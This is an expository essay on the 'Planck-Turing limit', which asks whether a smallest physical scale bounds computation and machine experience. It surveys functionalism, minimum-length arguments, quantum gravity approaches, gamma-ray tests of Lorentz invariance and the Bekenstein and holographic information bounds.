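# The Planck-Turing limit: does the smallest scale of physics bound the computation of experience?

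## What the Planck-Turing limit proposes

The Planck-Turing limit is a little-used name for a supposed smallest scale of computation. It relies on a conjecture in physics that nature has a smallest scale, somewhere near the Planck length of about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres and the Planck time of about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, where physicists expect quantum theory and gravity to matter together. It also relies on a result from the theory of computing that a Turing machine, the abstract computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, can in principle simulate any system with finitely many distinguishable states. If both hold, a computer could reproduce any limited part of the world, including a brain, and no computation could take place below nature's smallest scale.

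The Planck-Turing limit raises the question of whether, if the physical world is grainy, there is a scale below which nothing can compute experience, and whether such a floor would rule out a machine with a mind. Taken by itself, the idea makes machine minds easier to believe in, although the word "limit" suggests that it rules them out.

### Where the phrase comes from

The term "Planck-Turing limit" has no settled definition. The closest vocabulary comes from J. Andrew Ross, a philosopher who worked in science publishing and software. In *Mindworlds*, a set of slides for a consciousness conference in Tucson, Ross (2002) wrote that "each of us forms a microcosm", a private world of experience, and that we all share a single cosmos. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote "I am my world" and added "the microcosm" in brackets. Ross also says that Planck's constant limits the number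 of states we can distinguish in a world.

Planck's constant, which is easy to confuse with the Planck length, is an amount of action (energy multiplied by time), roughly 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It limits how precisely certain pairs of quantities can be defined together. The more precisely defined a particle's position is, the less precisely defined its momentum is, but position on its own can still take any value. A smallest length arises only when gravity is included, and Ross drew no conclusion about minds from that. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff had proposed that consciousness arises from events in the geometry of space and time at the Planck scale. Ross replied that such events lie far below the scale of anything a brain does and are "probably irrelevant to consciousness".

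There is no good reason to credit Ross with the phrase "Planck-Turing limit", which does not appear in the slides. The index of Ross's *G.O.D. Is Great* (2010) lists the Turing machine but not Planck. The index of Ross's *Psychophysics* (2026) lists both but has no entry that joins them, although the book describes worlds of consciousness as "relatively small and grainy".

An engineering version of the question predates the slides. In October 1997, a contributor to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, asked how much computing power could fit into a unit of volume, given "Planck space", the speed of light and the density at which matter collapses into a black hole. *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"* (1997) argued in reply that there is no limit, because negative matter, which nobody has ever found, would let a designer pack in any amount of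 machinery at zero net mass, and because some physical processes are beyond any Turing machine. The following June, Sandberg (1998), in *Re: AI singularity and turtles turtles turtles*, speculated about "sub-Planck computing", starting from a model in which space and time emerge from a network of nodes and bonds. Sandberg prefaced the idea with a warning of "wild handwaving". Both exchanges are about the power of machines and don't discuss experience.

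As a working definition, the Planck-Turing limit is the conjecture that physical processes have a finest grain, so a bounded region has finitely many distinguishable states, a Turing machine can reproduce it, and no computation can be finer than that grain. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

Ross's word "microcosm" is ambiguous, because it can mean a world inside a computer or a world inside a head. The standard toy example of a world inside a computer is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak describe patterns on such a grid that act as Turing machines, and imagine creatures made of these patterns running their own simulations. Ross combines the two senses by treating an experienced world as a virtual reality that the brain builds "bit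 by bit, as in a computer simulation". But the pixels of a simulated landscape, the transistors that produce it and the finest differences a viewer notices in it have separate sizes, and a limit on one need not limit the others.

### The concepts behind it

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A system with N distinguishable states can hold log2 N bits, so a system with eight states can hold three bits. The number of states grows far faster than the number of bits. A string of 300 bits, less than a line of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

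A finite-state machine has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. A traffic light is one, and a table with a line for each colour describes it completely. Turing called these "discrete-state machines", as Beckman recalls in an essay on virtual environments. A Turing machine adds an unlimited tape. Its head reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table fixes which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A single Turing machine can do the work of all the others if it is given the right program. Wolfram's *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* treats this property, called universality, as the key to the whole subject. No real computer has an unlimited tape, so a laptop is strictly a very large finite-state machine. If the Planck-Turing limit holds, so is everything else of limited size.

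*The Church-Turing Thesis*, a survey of the subject, points out that the original thesis concerned human computation, the kind that a clerk carries out by rote with pencil and paper. The version that matters for brains is the much bolder physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

Planck units are combinations of three constants: the speed of light c, the gravitational constant G and the reduced Planck constant ħ, which is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The Planck length is √(ħG/c³), and the Planck time is the time that light takes to cross it. A Planck unit is not necessarily a minimum. The Planck mass, for example, is about 22 micrograms, far heavier than any known particle. The claim that the Planck length is the smallest length therefore needs a separate argument.

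Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind or an experience, so the material performing it does not matter. Percy (2024) explains that a great many physical systems could in principle run the algorithm, because a universal Turing machine needs only very simple parts, such as NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. The popular form of the view is mind uploading, which Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded* opposes. It describes the hope of running a mind on a faster computer, as one runs an old arcade game on a modern PC.

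Functionalism is controversial mainly because behaving intelligently and having experience seem to be different things. Anyone can check whether a machine solves equations or holds a conversation, but these abilities don't settle whether there is anything it is like to be that machine. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrates the difference with the zombie, a being that acts like a person but has no inner life. Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, takes up the same question through Iain Banks's novel *Excession*, in which enormously intelligent spaceships explore mathematical worlds they have invented. The ships' theorems would prove that they are intelligent, but not whether they have experience. Physical grain matters more for experience than for intelligence because a machine can match a person's answers without matching the fine detail of the person's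 brain, whereas an experience might, for all anyone knows, depend on that detail.

### The argument in five steps

The reasoning from grain to minds goes like this:

1. Nature has a smallest grain.
2. A bounded region therefore has finitely many distinguishable states.
3. Anything with finitely many states is computable.
4. A brain is such a region.
5. Experience depends only on those states.

The support for a smallest grain is theoretical. According to Motion Mountain's *The fascination of minimum length and minimum time*, arguments that combine quantum theory with gravity imply that no measurement can be more precise than twice the Planck length. Even if this is right and reflects a real grain in nature, it does not follow that a region of space has finitely many states. A cubic centimetre contains about 2.4 × 10^98 cubes one Planck length on a side. If each cube can only be on or off,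 the number of states is 2 raised to that power, which is enormous but finite. But if each cube carries a field whose strength can take any value between 0 and 1, the region has infinitely many states, however large the cubes are.

So the "therefore" in step 2 needs another premise, that there is a limit on how much information a region can hold. Physicists have candidates for this limit. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* ties the information a device can process to its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can vary. The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a system of given size and energy, and the physicist Paul Davies concludes, in Plus' *High fidelity*, that the observable universe can hold only a finite amount. If a limit of this kind holds, step 2 doesn't need a smallest length, because even a region of perfectly smooth space could have only finitely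 many distinguishable states.

The proposal counts only distinguishable states, meaning those that a measurement could tell apart. There are fewer of these than there are states in the mathematics of quantum theory. A quantum bit, for example, can be in any of a continuous range of blends of 0 and 1, but no single measurement can tell more than two of them apart with certainty.

A region with finitely many states is computable if a fixed rule governs how it moves from one state to the next. If the region has N states, the rule can be written as a table with N lines. A Turing machine with that table can look up the present state, write down its successor and repeat. If the rule involves chance, each line gives the odds of the possible successors, to as many decimal places as anyone wants. This shows only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could write it, store it or wait for it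 to finish. For the 300-bit system above, the table would already have more lines than the universe has atoms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that, if certain ideas in quantum gravity are correct, an ordinary computer could simulate the observable universe in about 2^(10^122) steps.

Because the claim is about existence, practical failures do not refute it. Physicists have had trouble simulating some known particles on a computer's grid, and people have occasionally taken this as evidence that nature does not compute. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson separates the question of whether today's methods can simulate today's physics from the question of whether a Turing machine could simulate any physical process. Even if today's methods fail, the second question remains open.

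For anyone who accepts the other steps, the least contentious one is that a brain is a region of this sort. In the 2002 slides, Ross compared brains with computers and found them similar. A computer is a classical machine with finitely many inner states and fixed rules. A brain is subject to quantum physics, but it has "a vast but probably finite number of inner states" and its rules are presumably fixed. Light and sound keep reaching the brain, so it is never sealed off, but the same counting applies to a wider region that includes the body and the room.

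### What follows for machine minds

Whether the argument shows that a machine could have experience depends on how we read its last step. On a weaker reading, two brains in exactly the same physical state would have the same experience. Most scientists would accept that, but it doesn't imply that any machine has a mind. A computer that steps through the brain's table records the brain's states without being in them, just as a computer simulating rain doesn't get wet. On a stronger reading, called computational functionalism, experience depends on the pattern of states and transitions, whatever the pattern is made of. Since some program has the same pattern as the brain, a machine running that program would then have the brain's experience.

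The blog Critique of Pure Interest (2015) raises the same question about physics as a whole, asking whether computations merely model physical processes or whether the processes are computations. Finite grain does not settle this, because it guarantees at most that an exact enough model exists. The five steps still favour machine minds, because if they are sound, they rule out the objection that the brain contains infinite detail that every program must leave out.

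The limit rules out machine minds only if experience also requires detail that machines cannot reach. This detail is hard to locate. It cannot lie below the finest grain, because according to the proposal nothing exists there. It might lie above the grain and below the resolution of present computers, but then the obstacle is the size of the computer. Marking a point on a metre rule to the nearest Planck length takes 116 bits, which any phone can store in fifteen bytes. About 217 more bits would mark it to within 10^-100 metres, far finer than the supposed grain of space. The claim that no computation can be finer than nature's grain applies to the computer's moving parts and does not limit the precision of the numbers it handles. The greater demand on a computer comes from the number of quantities it must track, and that demand is finite if the proposal is right.

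A critic can also attack the steps of the argument, as Penrose does by holding that the physics of the brain is uncomputable. Aaronson's *Can computers become conscious?* summarises Penrose's case as resting on Gödel's theorem, quantum gravity and structures inside cells called microtubules. His view is incompatible with the Planck-Turing limit, because if a Turing machine can reproduce every bounded region, it can reproduce a brain.

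A critic can also reject functionalism and say that the material matters. This is a respectable position, and it leaves much more room for machine minds than it seems to, as Ross's work shows. The 2002 slides propose that conscious states are states of an electromagnetic field in the brain, so the right program on the wrong hardware might produce no consciousness, but they conclude that artificial consciousness is possible in principle. In *Omniscience* (2019), Ross thought that artificial neural networks could be conscious "just as readily in principle as human brains". By 2026 Ross expected quantum computers to qualify as conscious and thought that the conscious states of present machines, if any, would be tiny. In each version the obstacle is the way engineers build the machine. The smallest scale of physics could be an obstacle only if it affected brains and computers differently, and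 both are made of the same matter.

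## Whether space and time have a smallest grain

The argument for the Planck-Turing limit begins with the claim that nature has a smallest grain. No experiment has found one. Physicists expect it near 10^-35 metres because of dimensional analysis and a few thought experiments about measurement, but neither shows that space is divided into cells.

### Where the Planck length comes from

The calculation goes back to Max Planck in 1899. The speed of light c has the unit m/s, the reduced Planck constant ħ has kg·m²/s, and the gravitational constant G has m³/(kg·s²). Suppose the product ħ^a × G^b × c^d is a length. The kilograms cancel only if a = b, and the seconds then cancel only if d = −3a. That leaves metres to the power 2a, so a must be ½. The only such length is therefore √(ħG/c³), the Planck length.

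We can't tell from units alone whether the important length is this one or one ten times longer, or what happens there. For a long time most physicists thought nothing happened at that scale. Hossenfelder (2013), in *Minimal Length Scale Scenarios for Quantum Gravity*, quotes the physicist C. A. Mead, who remembered that in the 1960s nearly every theorist Mead consulted was sure the Planck length could never play a fundamental role.

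### The black-hole argument

Mead was defending the claim, which the Soviet physicist Matvei Bronstein had anticipated in 1936, that gravity limits how finely anyone can measure. To see a detail of size Δx, an experimenter needs light with a wavelength of about Δx or less. A photon of that wavelength has an energy of about ħc/Δx, so halving Δx doubles the energy. In general relativity, an energy E packed into a radius smaller than 2GE/c⁴ collapses into a black hole, from which no signal returns. As Δx decreases, the wavelength shrinks and the radius of the black hole the photon could form grows. The two are equal when Δx = 2Għ/(c³Δx), which gives Δx = √2 × √(ħG/c³), or about 1.4 Planck lengths. Beyond that point, more energy only makes a larger black hole, which hides a larger region.

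A single particle would need an energy of around 10^19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), roughly what a tank of petrol releases. According to *On quantum gravity tests with composite particles*, this is 15 orders of magnitude beyond the Large Hadron Collider.

In 1964 Mead reached the same limit without a black hole. A photon of energy E passes a particle within a region of radius R, which it takes a time R/c to cross. During that time the photon's gravity accelerates the particle by about GE/(c²R²), giving it a speed of about GE/(c³R) and moving it about GE/c⁴. The experimenter doesn't know the photon's exact direction, and so doesn't know which way the particle moved, so this distance adds to the blur. The ordinary blur, from the wavelength, is about ħc/E. The product of the two is about ħG/c³, the square of the Planck length, whatever the photon's energy. Lowering one blur therefore raises the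 other, and they can't both be shorter than the Planck length.

Measuring a distance by timing a light signal to a mirror and back runs into the same limit, as Rossi, Cacciatori and Pesci (2026) explain in *Minimum Spacetime Length and the Thermodynamics of Spacetime*. The clock drifts during the round trip because quantum theory doesn't allow it to have both an exact position and an exact speed. A heavier clock drifts less, but one that is too heavy for the distance being measured forms a black hole that contains the whole experiment.

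The weak point is the shape of the probe, because energy that is thin in one direction and wide in the others need not collapse. Tomassini and Viaggiu argued from this that only volumes of spacetime have a minimum, and that a single distance could be arbitrarily short. Hossenfelder (2012), in *Can we measure structures to a precision better than the Planck length?*, replied that they had limited the size of the probe without working out how its gravity disturbs the particle being measured. Hossenfelder tried the most favourable case, a cosmic string, which is a hypothetical line of concentrated energy whose gravity wouldn't pull on the particle at all. A hard enough collision still bends the string, and the blur is again about a Planck length. One possible exception comes from string theory, where extended objects called D-branes might resolve shorter distances if the measurement takes longer.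 The limit looks robust, but Hossenfelder still calls a minimal length "an expectation rather than a knowledge".

### Blur without cells

Even if the argument is sound, it limits only what anyone can find out and doesn't show that space itself is grainy. In both derivations, the photon moves through smooth space. Garay's review, *Quantum gravity and minimum length*, compares the limit to the speed of light. A rocket can accelerate forever without reaching light speed. Similarly, the coordinates of two events are continuous and can be brought as close together as a physicist likes, but the physical distance between the events never falls below the Planck length.

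Hossenfelder describes a result that makes the difference between blur and cells precise. If every position has a minimum uncertainty, a field cannot vary arbitrarily fast from place to place, so its values at a dense enough set of separate points determine it everywhere in between. Digital audio relies on the same theorem, since 44,100 samples a second are enough to determine a sound that contains no frequency above about 22,000 hertz. Any dense enough set of points will do, so no particular set is physically special. The field is continuous, yet a finite number of samples per cubic metre describes it completely. But each sample may be a number with endless decimals, so limiting the field to a finite number of states requires a separate limit on information.

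Quantum theory doesn't divide space into cells either. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, says that the discreteness Planck discovered belongs to phase space, the abstract space that pairs each position with a momentum. A quantum state takes up a minimum area there, but that area can be arbitrarily narrow in position if it is long enough in momentum. The equations still use real numbers, which can have infinitely many decimal places. The physicist John Wheeler expected space at the Planck scale to be a foam of violent fluctuations. Penrose takes this as a sign that the smooth picture of space fails at that scale, but notes that a foam looks nothing like a grid.

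Physicists have mistaken the limit of a theory for a limit of nature before. In 1938 Werner Heisenberg argued for a shortest length on the scale of the atomic nucleus. The theory of radioactive decay then in use implied that particles colliding at high energy would produce showers of new ones, and Heisenberg reasoned that these showers would spoil any finer measurement. The theory was incomplete, and experimenters have since probed far shorter distances. Hossenfelder thinks the black-hole argument does not simply repeat this error. Heisenberg applied a quantum theory beyond the range where it holds, while the black-hole argument extends a classical theory, and several of the quantum theories that might replace that classical theory keep the limit.

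### Grain in theories of quantum gravity

Ordinary quantum field theory, the basis of particle physics, treats space and time as continuous. In the 1930s many physicists thought the theory needed a shortest length, because sums over ever shorter distances came out infinite. Renormalisation removed that need by absorbing the infinities into a few measured quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge. The method fails for gravity, where it would require infinitely many measured quantities. This failure is a reason to expect new physics near the Planck length, although space and time might still be continuous in the new physics.

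In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings. A string can't resolve anything much shorter than itself, and extra energy makes it spread out. The uncertainty in its position is about ħ/Δp + ℓ²Δp/ħ, where Δp is the uncertainty in its momentum and ℓ is its length. The first term falls as Δp grows and the second rises, so the total never drops below 2ℓ. This is again a limit on resolution, and the strings usually move through a continuous background.

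Loop quantum gravity comes closer to dividing space into cells. The area of a physical surface takes only certain values, much as an electron in an atom has only certain energies. Rossi and colleagues give the smallest area as 4√3πγ times the square of the Planck length, where γ is a free parameter that they put at around 1 by matching the theory to the entropy of black holes. With γ = 1, this is about 22 square Planck lengths. *The Unbearable Indefiniteness of Spacetime* raises an apparent conflict with relativity, in which lengths contract for a moving observer, so someone moving fast enough ought to find a length below the minimum. One reply is that the possible areas might be the same for every observer, with only the odds of each value changing. Electron spin behaves similarly, taking one of two values along whichever axis an experimenter picks, even though the axis can turn smoothly.

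*Quantum gravity phenomenology at the dawn of the multi-messenger era* (2021) lists causal set theory among the approaches with a minimal length. Its grain is the most literal of these, because spacetime in this theory is a collection of separate events, together with the facts about which events can influence which. The number of events in a region gives its volume. The theory's supporters scatter the events at random rather than in rows, because a random scatter looks the same to observers in relative motion.

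Other approaches are harder to classify. In non-commutative geometry, the coordinates of an event can't all have exact values at once. Asymptotically safe gravity extends a continuous theory to unlimited energy. But gravity's strength changes with energy, so distances measured in Planck units may still stop shrinking.

Rossi and colleagues treat a minimum length as a feature these theories share. The theories' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all build on the same three constants, none has experimental support, and they differ on which quantity has a minimum. Only causal set theory replaces continuous spacetime outright with separate pieces.

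### Looking for the grain with gamma rays

According to *Physics on Smallest Scales* (2012), a minimal length could lie anywhere between the Planck length and 10^-19 metres, a range of about 16 orders of magnitude. But some kinds of grain would violate Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and this would leave traces at energies astronomers can observe.

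If space were a fixed grid, anyone moving relative to it would find its points closer together along the direction of travel, so the grid would single out one state of motion. The speed of light would also depend on its wavelength, because waves on a grid slow down as their wavelength approaches the spacing. Over billions of years, a minute difference in speed adds up to a delay that telescopes can measure.

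Astronomers write the speed of a photon of energy E as c[1 ∓ ((n+1)/2)(E/E_QG)^n], with a minus sign if higher-energy light is slower and a plus sign if it is faster. E_QG is the energy at which this dependence on energy would become strong. The effect is linear if n = 1 and quadratic if n = 2. If the cause lies at the Planck scale, E_QG should be near the Planck energy of 1.22 × 10^19 GeV.

Gamma-ray bursts suit the test because they are bright, brief and far away. On 9 October 2022 the LHAASO observatory in Sichuan began recording GRB 221009A, the brightest burst ever seen. It detected more than 64,000 photons with energies of 0.2 to 7 teraelectronvolts (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV). The light had travelled for about two billion years. A linear effect at the Planck energy would have delayed a 1 TeV photon by about six seconds. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz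 Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, sorted the photons into ten energy bands, compared their arrival times and found no significant delay. For the case where higher-energy photons travel more slowly, they put E_QG above 1.0 × 10^20 GeV, about eight times the Planck energy, which their abstract rounds up to ten. Piran and Ofengeim (2023), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A*, used the public data and got a limit of 5.9 times the Planck energy. An older limit of 9.3 × 10^19 GeV, from the Fermi satellite's observations of GRB 090510, is about as strong but rests on far fewer photons.

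These tests are hard to interpret because a burst may not emit all its photons together. *Minimal-length kinematics of coherent light and a proposed two-color vacuum chronoscopy* (2026) points out that the strongest limits from the Fermi data depend on an assumed pattern of emission. *Hierarchical Test of Lorentz Invariance with Gamma-Ray Burst Spectral-Lag Measurements* (2025) more cautiously combined 32 bursts and fitted the delays at the source with flexible curves. The linear limit fell to 4.37 × 10^16 GeV, less than one per cent of the Planck energy. The same analysis gave a probability of about 90 per cent that E_QG lies below the Planck energy, but the paper does not count this as significant evidence of an effect. Taken alone, the analysis leaves a Planck-scale delay possible. But for such a delay to have gone unseen, GRB 221009A would have had to emit its energetic photons early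 by just the right amount, and GRB 090510, at a different distance, would have had to emit its own early by a different amount.

If energetic light were faster than ordinary light, astronomers could detect the difference without timing it. Photons above some energy would decay into an electron and a positron or split into several weaker photons, so the light from a distant source would stop abruptly at that energy. *The first 10years of the HAWC Gamma-Ray Observatory* (2025) reports limits more than 1,800 times the Planck energy from photons above 100 TeV. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2026) sets much stronger limits using photons of up to 3,700 TeV from a double star about 29,000 light-years away. Only two photons had energies above about 2,500 TeV, but other sources and stray cosmic rays should have contributed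 only about 0.02 events in that range.

The table gives the lowest value of E_QG that each observation allows, in multiples of the Planck energy.

| Observation | Method | Linear effect | Quadratic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRB 090510 (Fermi) | arrival times, slower light | 7.6 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| GRB 221009A (LHAASO) | arrival times, slower light | 8.2 | 5.7 × 10^-8 |
| 32 bursts combined | arrival times | 0.0036 | 2.5 × 10^-11 |
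| Cygnus X-3 (LHAASO) | photon decay (linear) and photon splitting (quadratic), faster light | 2.2 million | 0.014 |

These results count heavily against any grain that changes the speed of light in direct proportion to its energy, but they do not exclude a plain grid. On a row of points a distance a apart, where each point affects only its neighbours, a wave travels at c × cos(ka/2), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For long waves this is close to c(1 − k²a²/8), so the effect is quadratic. Putting LHAASO's quadratic limit for slower light into this formula gives a spacing below about 10^-27 metres, which still allows a grid some sixty million times coarser than the Planck length. The much tighter limit from Cygnus X-3 does not apply, because this kind of grid slows light down. *Is There New Physics Beyond 30 TeV in the BOAT?* (2025) also treats the quadratic case for slower light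 as open, with limits of about 10^-7 of the Planck energy. Hossenfelder notes that other evidence already constrains broken Lorentz symmetry strongly, so a grid is doubtful, but gamma-ray timing has not ruled it out. Proposals to detect a simulated universe by its lattice rely on similar traces.

These tests can entirely miss a grain that has no preferred state of motion. In 1947 the physicist Hartland Snyder showed that a minimal length need not conflict with Lorentz invariance, and randomly scattered causal sets also avoid the conflict. Other theories deform special relativity so that all observers agree on the Planck energy. Only some of them make the speed of light depend on its energy. *Time-of-flight fuzziness from deformed relativistic symmetries* (2026) derives a random spread in arrival times instead of a steady delay. The spread vanishes as a particle's speed approaches that of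 light, so gamma rays are probably the wrong place to look for it.

### Floridi's objection

A future observatory might still find a delay that fits a grid. However, Floridi argues in *Against Digital Ontology* that even a successful digital model would not show that reality is digital, because "digital" and "analogue" describe the level of abstraction at which we study something, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. For example, a traffic light has three states for a driver and a continuous range of wavelengths for the engineer who builds it.

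Floridi develops the argument through four archangels. Michael sees reality as it is and cuts it with an infinitely thin sword to find out whether it has gaps. Gabriel turns reality into a smooth signal, using a converter if it is digital. Raphael, who represents us, studies the signal at one level of abstraction after another, never reaches a last one, and so can't tell what Michael found. Uriel then arranges converters in a wheel, from digital to analogue and back again, so that what Raphael sees depends on his position around it. Floridi concludes, as Kant did about whether matter is endlessly divisible, that the question is misplaced. Science can learn about structure, the relations that stay the same all the way round the wheel.

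An obvious objection is that Gabriel's converter assumes the answer by making everything look analogue. Floridi replies that everyone in the debate agrees that parts of the world look analogue, so defenders of a digital world must explain how it could look that way.

The wheel is a weaker part of the argument. Its converters work with "as little loss of detail as needed", which still allows some loss. An analogue converter can preserve a string of digits, but a digital converter cannot exactly preserve a quantity with endless decimals. If nature has infinitely many distinguishable states, no finite digital description matches it exactly, and that is a difference in structure, which Floridi accepts as real. Floridi also appeals to the double-slit experiment, in which photons land like bullets when one slit is open and build up a wave pattern when both are. But opening a slit changes the apparatus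 as well as the description, and a single theory predicts both results.

History also counts against Floridi. Whether matter is grainy once seemed just as metaphysical a question, until physicists settled it by finding atoms. Gamma-ray timing could do the same for some kinds of grid, since the presence of a delay doesn't depend on the level of abstraction an astronomer chooses. Floridi can answer that physicists now describe the particles inside atoms as ripples in continuous fields, and that a grid might also rest on something continuous. This reply seems right, because an experiment can reveal grain at a particular scale but can't show that nothing continuous lies underneath.

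Floridi's argument is compatible with the Planck-Turing limit because it addresses only whether the universe is digital in itself, not whether a digital model of it could be adequate. A Turing machine needs only an adequate model to reproduce a region, since the proposal counts only the states that a measurement could tell apart. The machine therefore does not have to reproduce any smoothness below that level.

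## How much matter can store and how fast it can compute

The Planck-Turing limit does not require space to have a smallest unit if a bounded region can hold only a limited amount of information. The reasons to think this storage limit exists come from thermodynamics and black holes.

A system that could be in any of W equally likely microscopic states can store log2 W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so its memory is S/(k ln 2) bits. An upper limit on entropy is therefore also an upper limit on memory.

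### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most

S ≤ 2πkRE/(ħc).

The Bekenstein bound states that a system of radius R and energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. Substituting E = mc² gives a limit of about 2.6 × 10^43 bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it could hold no more than about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

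Bousso (2018) retraces the argument in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*. A box of hot gas that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it. From outside, a settled black hole has only a mass, an electric charge and a spin, so the total entropy of the world seems to have fallen, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In 1972 Bekenstein proposed that the black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. Two years later Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate, which fixed the entropy at S = kAc³/(4Għ). Apart from the factor k, this is a quarter of the horizon's area A in square Planck lengths.

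The horizon grows only when the hole gains energy, so adding a lot of entropy with very little energy could still break the second law. The way to try this is to lower the box towards the hole on a string. The box does work as it descends, which leaves it with less energy to give the hole. At the horizon it would have none left, and the hole wouldn't grow when it swallowed the box. But the centre of a box of radius R can't get closer to the horizon than R without part of the box already being inside. At that distance, the box still has a fraction Rc²/(4GM) of its original energy E, where M is the mass of the hole. Dropping it in adds ER/(4GM) to the hole's mass. Each small addition δM raises the hole's entropy by 8πkGMδM/(ħc), so the total rise is 2πkRE/(ħc). If the second law holds, the box cannot have contained more entropy than that.

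The gravitational constant and the black hole's mass cancel, so the result depends only on the box and should apply even if the box never goes near a black hole.

Physicists argued about this for two decades. William Unruh and Robert Wald held that known quantum effects already protect the second law near a horizon, whatever the box contains, so the law doesn't require a new bound. Other critics looked for counterexamples. Some quantum fields have negative energy when confined in a cavity, and for these the formula would require an entropy below zero. Bekenstein answered that E must include the whole system, including the cavity's walls, because all of it would have to go into the black hole. Including the walls removes the counterexample, but they weigh so much that, as Bousso points out, hardly any real system comes near the bound.

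### A limit that grows with surface area

Bekenstein's limit rises with energy, and gravity limits how much energy a region of fixed size can hold. A sphere of radius R that contains more energy than Rc⁴/(2G) collapses into a black hole. For a litre, this energy is equivalent to about seven times the mass of the Earth. Putting it into Bekenstein's formula gives S ≤ πkc³R²/(ħG), which is exactly the entropy of a black hole of radius R. Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind generalized this in the 1990s into a principle called the holographic bound, named after holograms because they store a three-dimensional scene on a surface.

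The holographic bound allows a little over one bit for every three square Planck lengths of a region's surface, or about 7 × 10^67 bits for a litre. A litre contains about 2.4 × 10^101 Planck-sized cubes, or some 4 × 10^33 for every bit. If the bound is right, those cubes can't each store a bit independently, so the popular picture of space as a three-dimensional grid of pixels overstates how much a region can hold.

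*Holography as an Information Principle in Quantum Gravity* (2026) explains why 't Hooft tied the information a region can hold to its surface area rather than its volume. In ordinary quantum field theory, the field at each place can vary independently, so the number of bits grows with the volume. But most of the states in that count have so much energy that the region would already have become a black hole. *The Entropy Bound for Local Quantum Field Theory* (Chen and Xiao, 2007) counts only the states that avoid collapse. In Planck units, radiation at temperature T in a box of width l has an entropy of about l³T³ and an energy of about l³T⁴. The energy must stay below about l, so T can't exceed l^(-1/2), and the entropy can't exceed l^(3/2). This limit is the surface area to the power ¾, or around 10^51 bits for a litre. Anything that isn't a black hole therefore seems to hold far less information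 than the holographic bound allows.

The simplest form of the bound also has exceptions. In a universe filled evenly with radiation, the entropy inside a sphere grows with the cube of its radius but the surface area grows only with the square, so a large enough sphere violates the bound. *The holographic principle*, a review of the subject, stresses that area does not limit the entropy of every volume it encloses. The version that has survived applies to the light rays that leave any surface at right angles, each followed only until the rays begin to spread apart. The entropy these rays cross is at most a quarter of the surface's area in Planck units. The review finds no realistic case that violates this version, but also no known law that implies it. The simple version is good enough for anything with weak gravity, such as a computer or a brain.

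The evidence for this is theoretical. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should have a temperature of less than a ten-millionth of a kelvin, far colder than the sky around it, so astronomers have little hope of seeing it radiate. The best independent support comes from string theory, where physicists have counted the quantum states of a few special kinds of black hole and found an entropy of exactly a quarter of the horizon's area in Planck units, as Hawking had calculated.

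### What Casini proved

Much of the dispute over Bekenstein's bound arose because S, E and R were not clearly defined. In quantum field theory, even empty space has fluctuations, and those on either side of any boundary are correlated. Describing only one side leaves out these correlations, and that alone gives the region infinite entropy, even when it is empty.

*Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Casini, 2008) builds on earlier work by Donald Marolf, Djordje Minic and Simon Ross. Casini subtracted from a region's entropy the entropy it would have if it were empty. The difference, ΔS, is finite. He also replaced the product of radius and energy with a quantity called ΔK. When the region is half of all space, ΔK is 2π/(ħc) times the energy in the region, with the energy at each point weighted by its distance from the boundary. For a compact object at a distance R from the boundary,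 ΔK is about 2πRE/(ħc), as in Bekenstein's formula.

The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how well someone could tell two states apart and is never negative. For an object and empty space, both described only within the region, it equals ΔK − ΔS, so ΔS can't exceed ΔK.

This also removes an old objection, the species problem. Suppose nature had a million kinds of photon, all alike except for a label. A box containing one photon of unknown kind would have about 20 bits of entropy. Adding more kinds would raise the entropy without raising the energy, until the entropy exceeded the bound. Casini's definition prevents this because the fluctuations of empty space also include every kind of photon. As the number of kinds grows, the single photon becomes harder to distinguish from the background, and ΔS levels off at the bound.

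Casini's theorem strongly supports the bound but makes it less informative about the Planck scale. The proof doesn't use gravity and assumes that space is continuous, so the bound is not evidence that space is discrete. Casini concluded that the bound "does not introduce new physical constraints" on quantum fields where gravity is weak, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) likewise traces it to quantum mechanics and special relativity alone.

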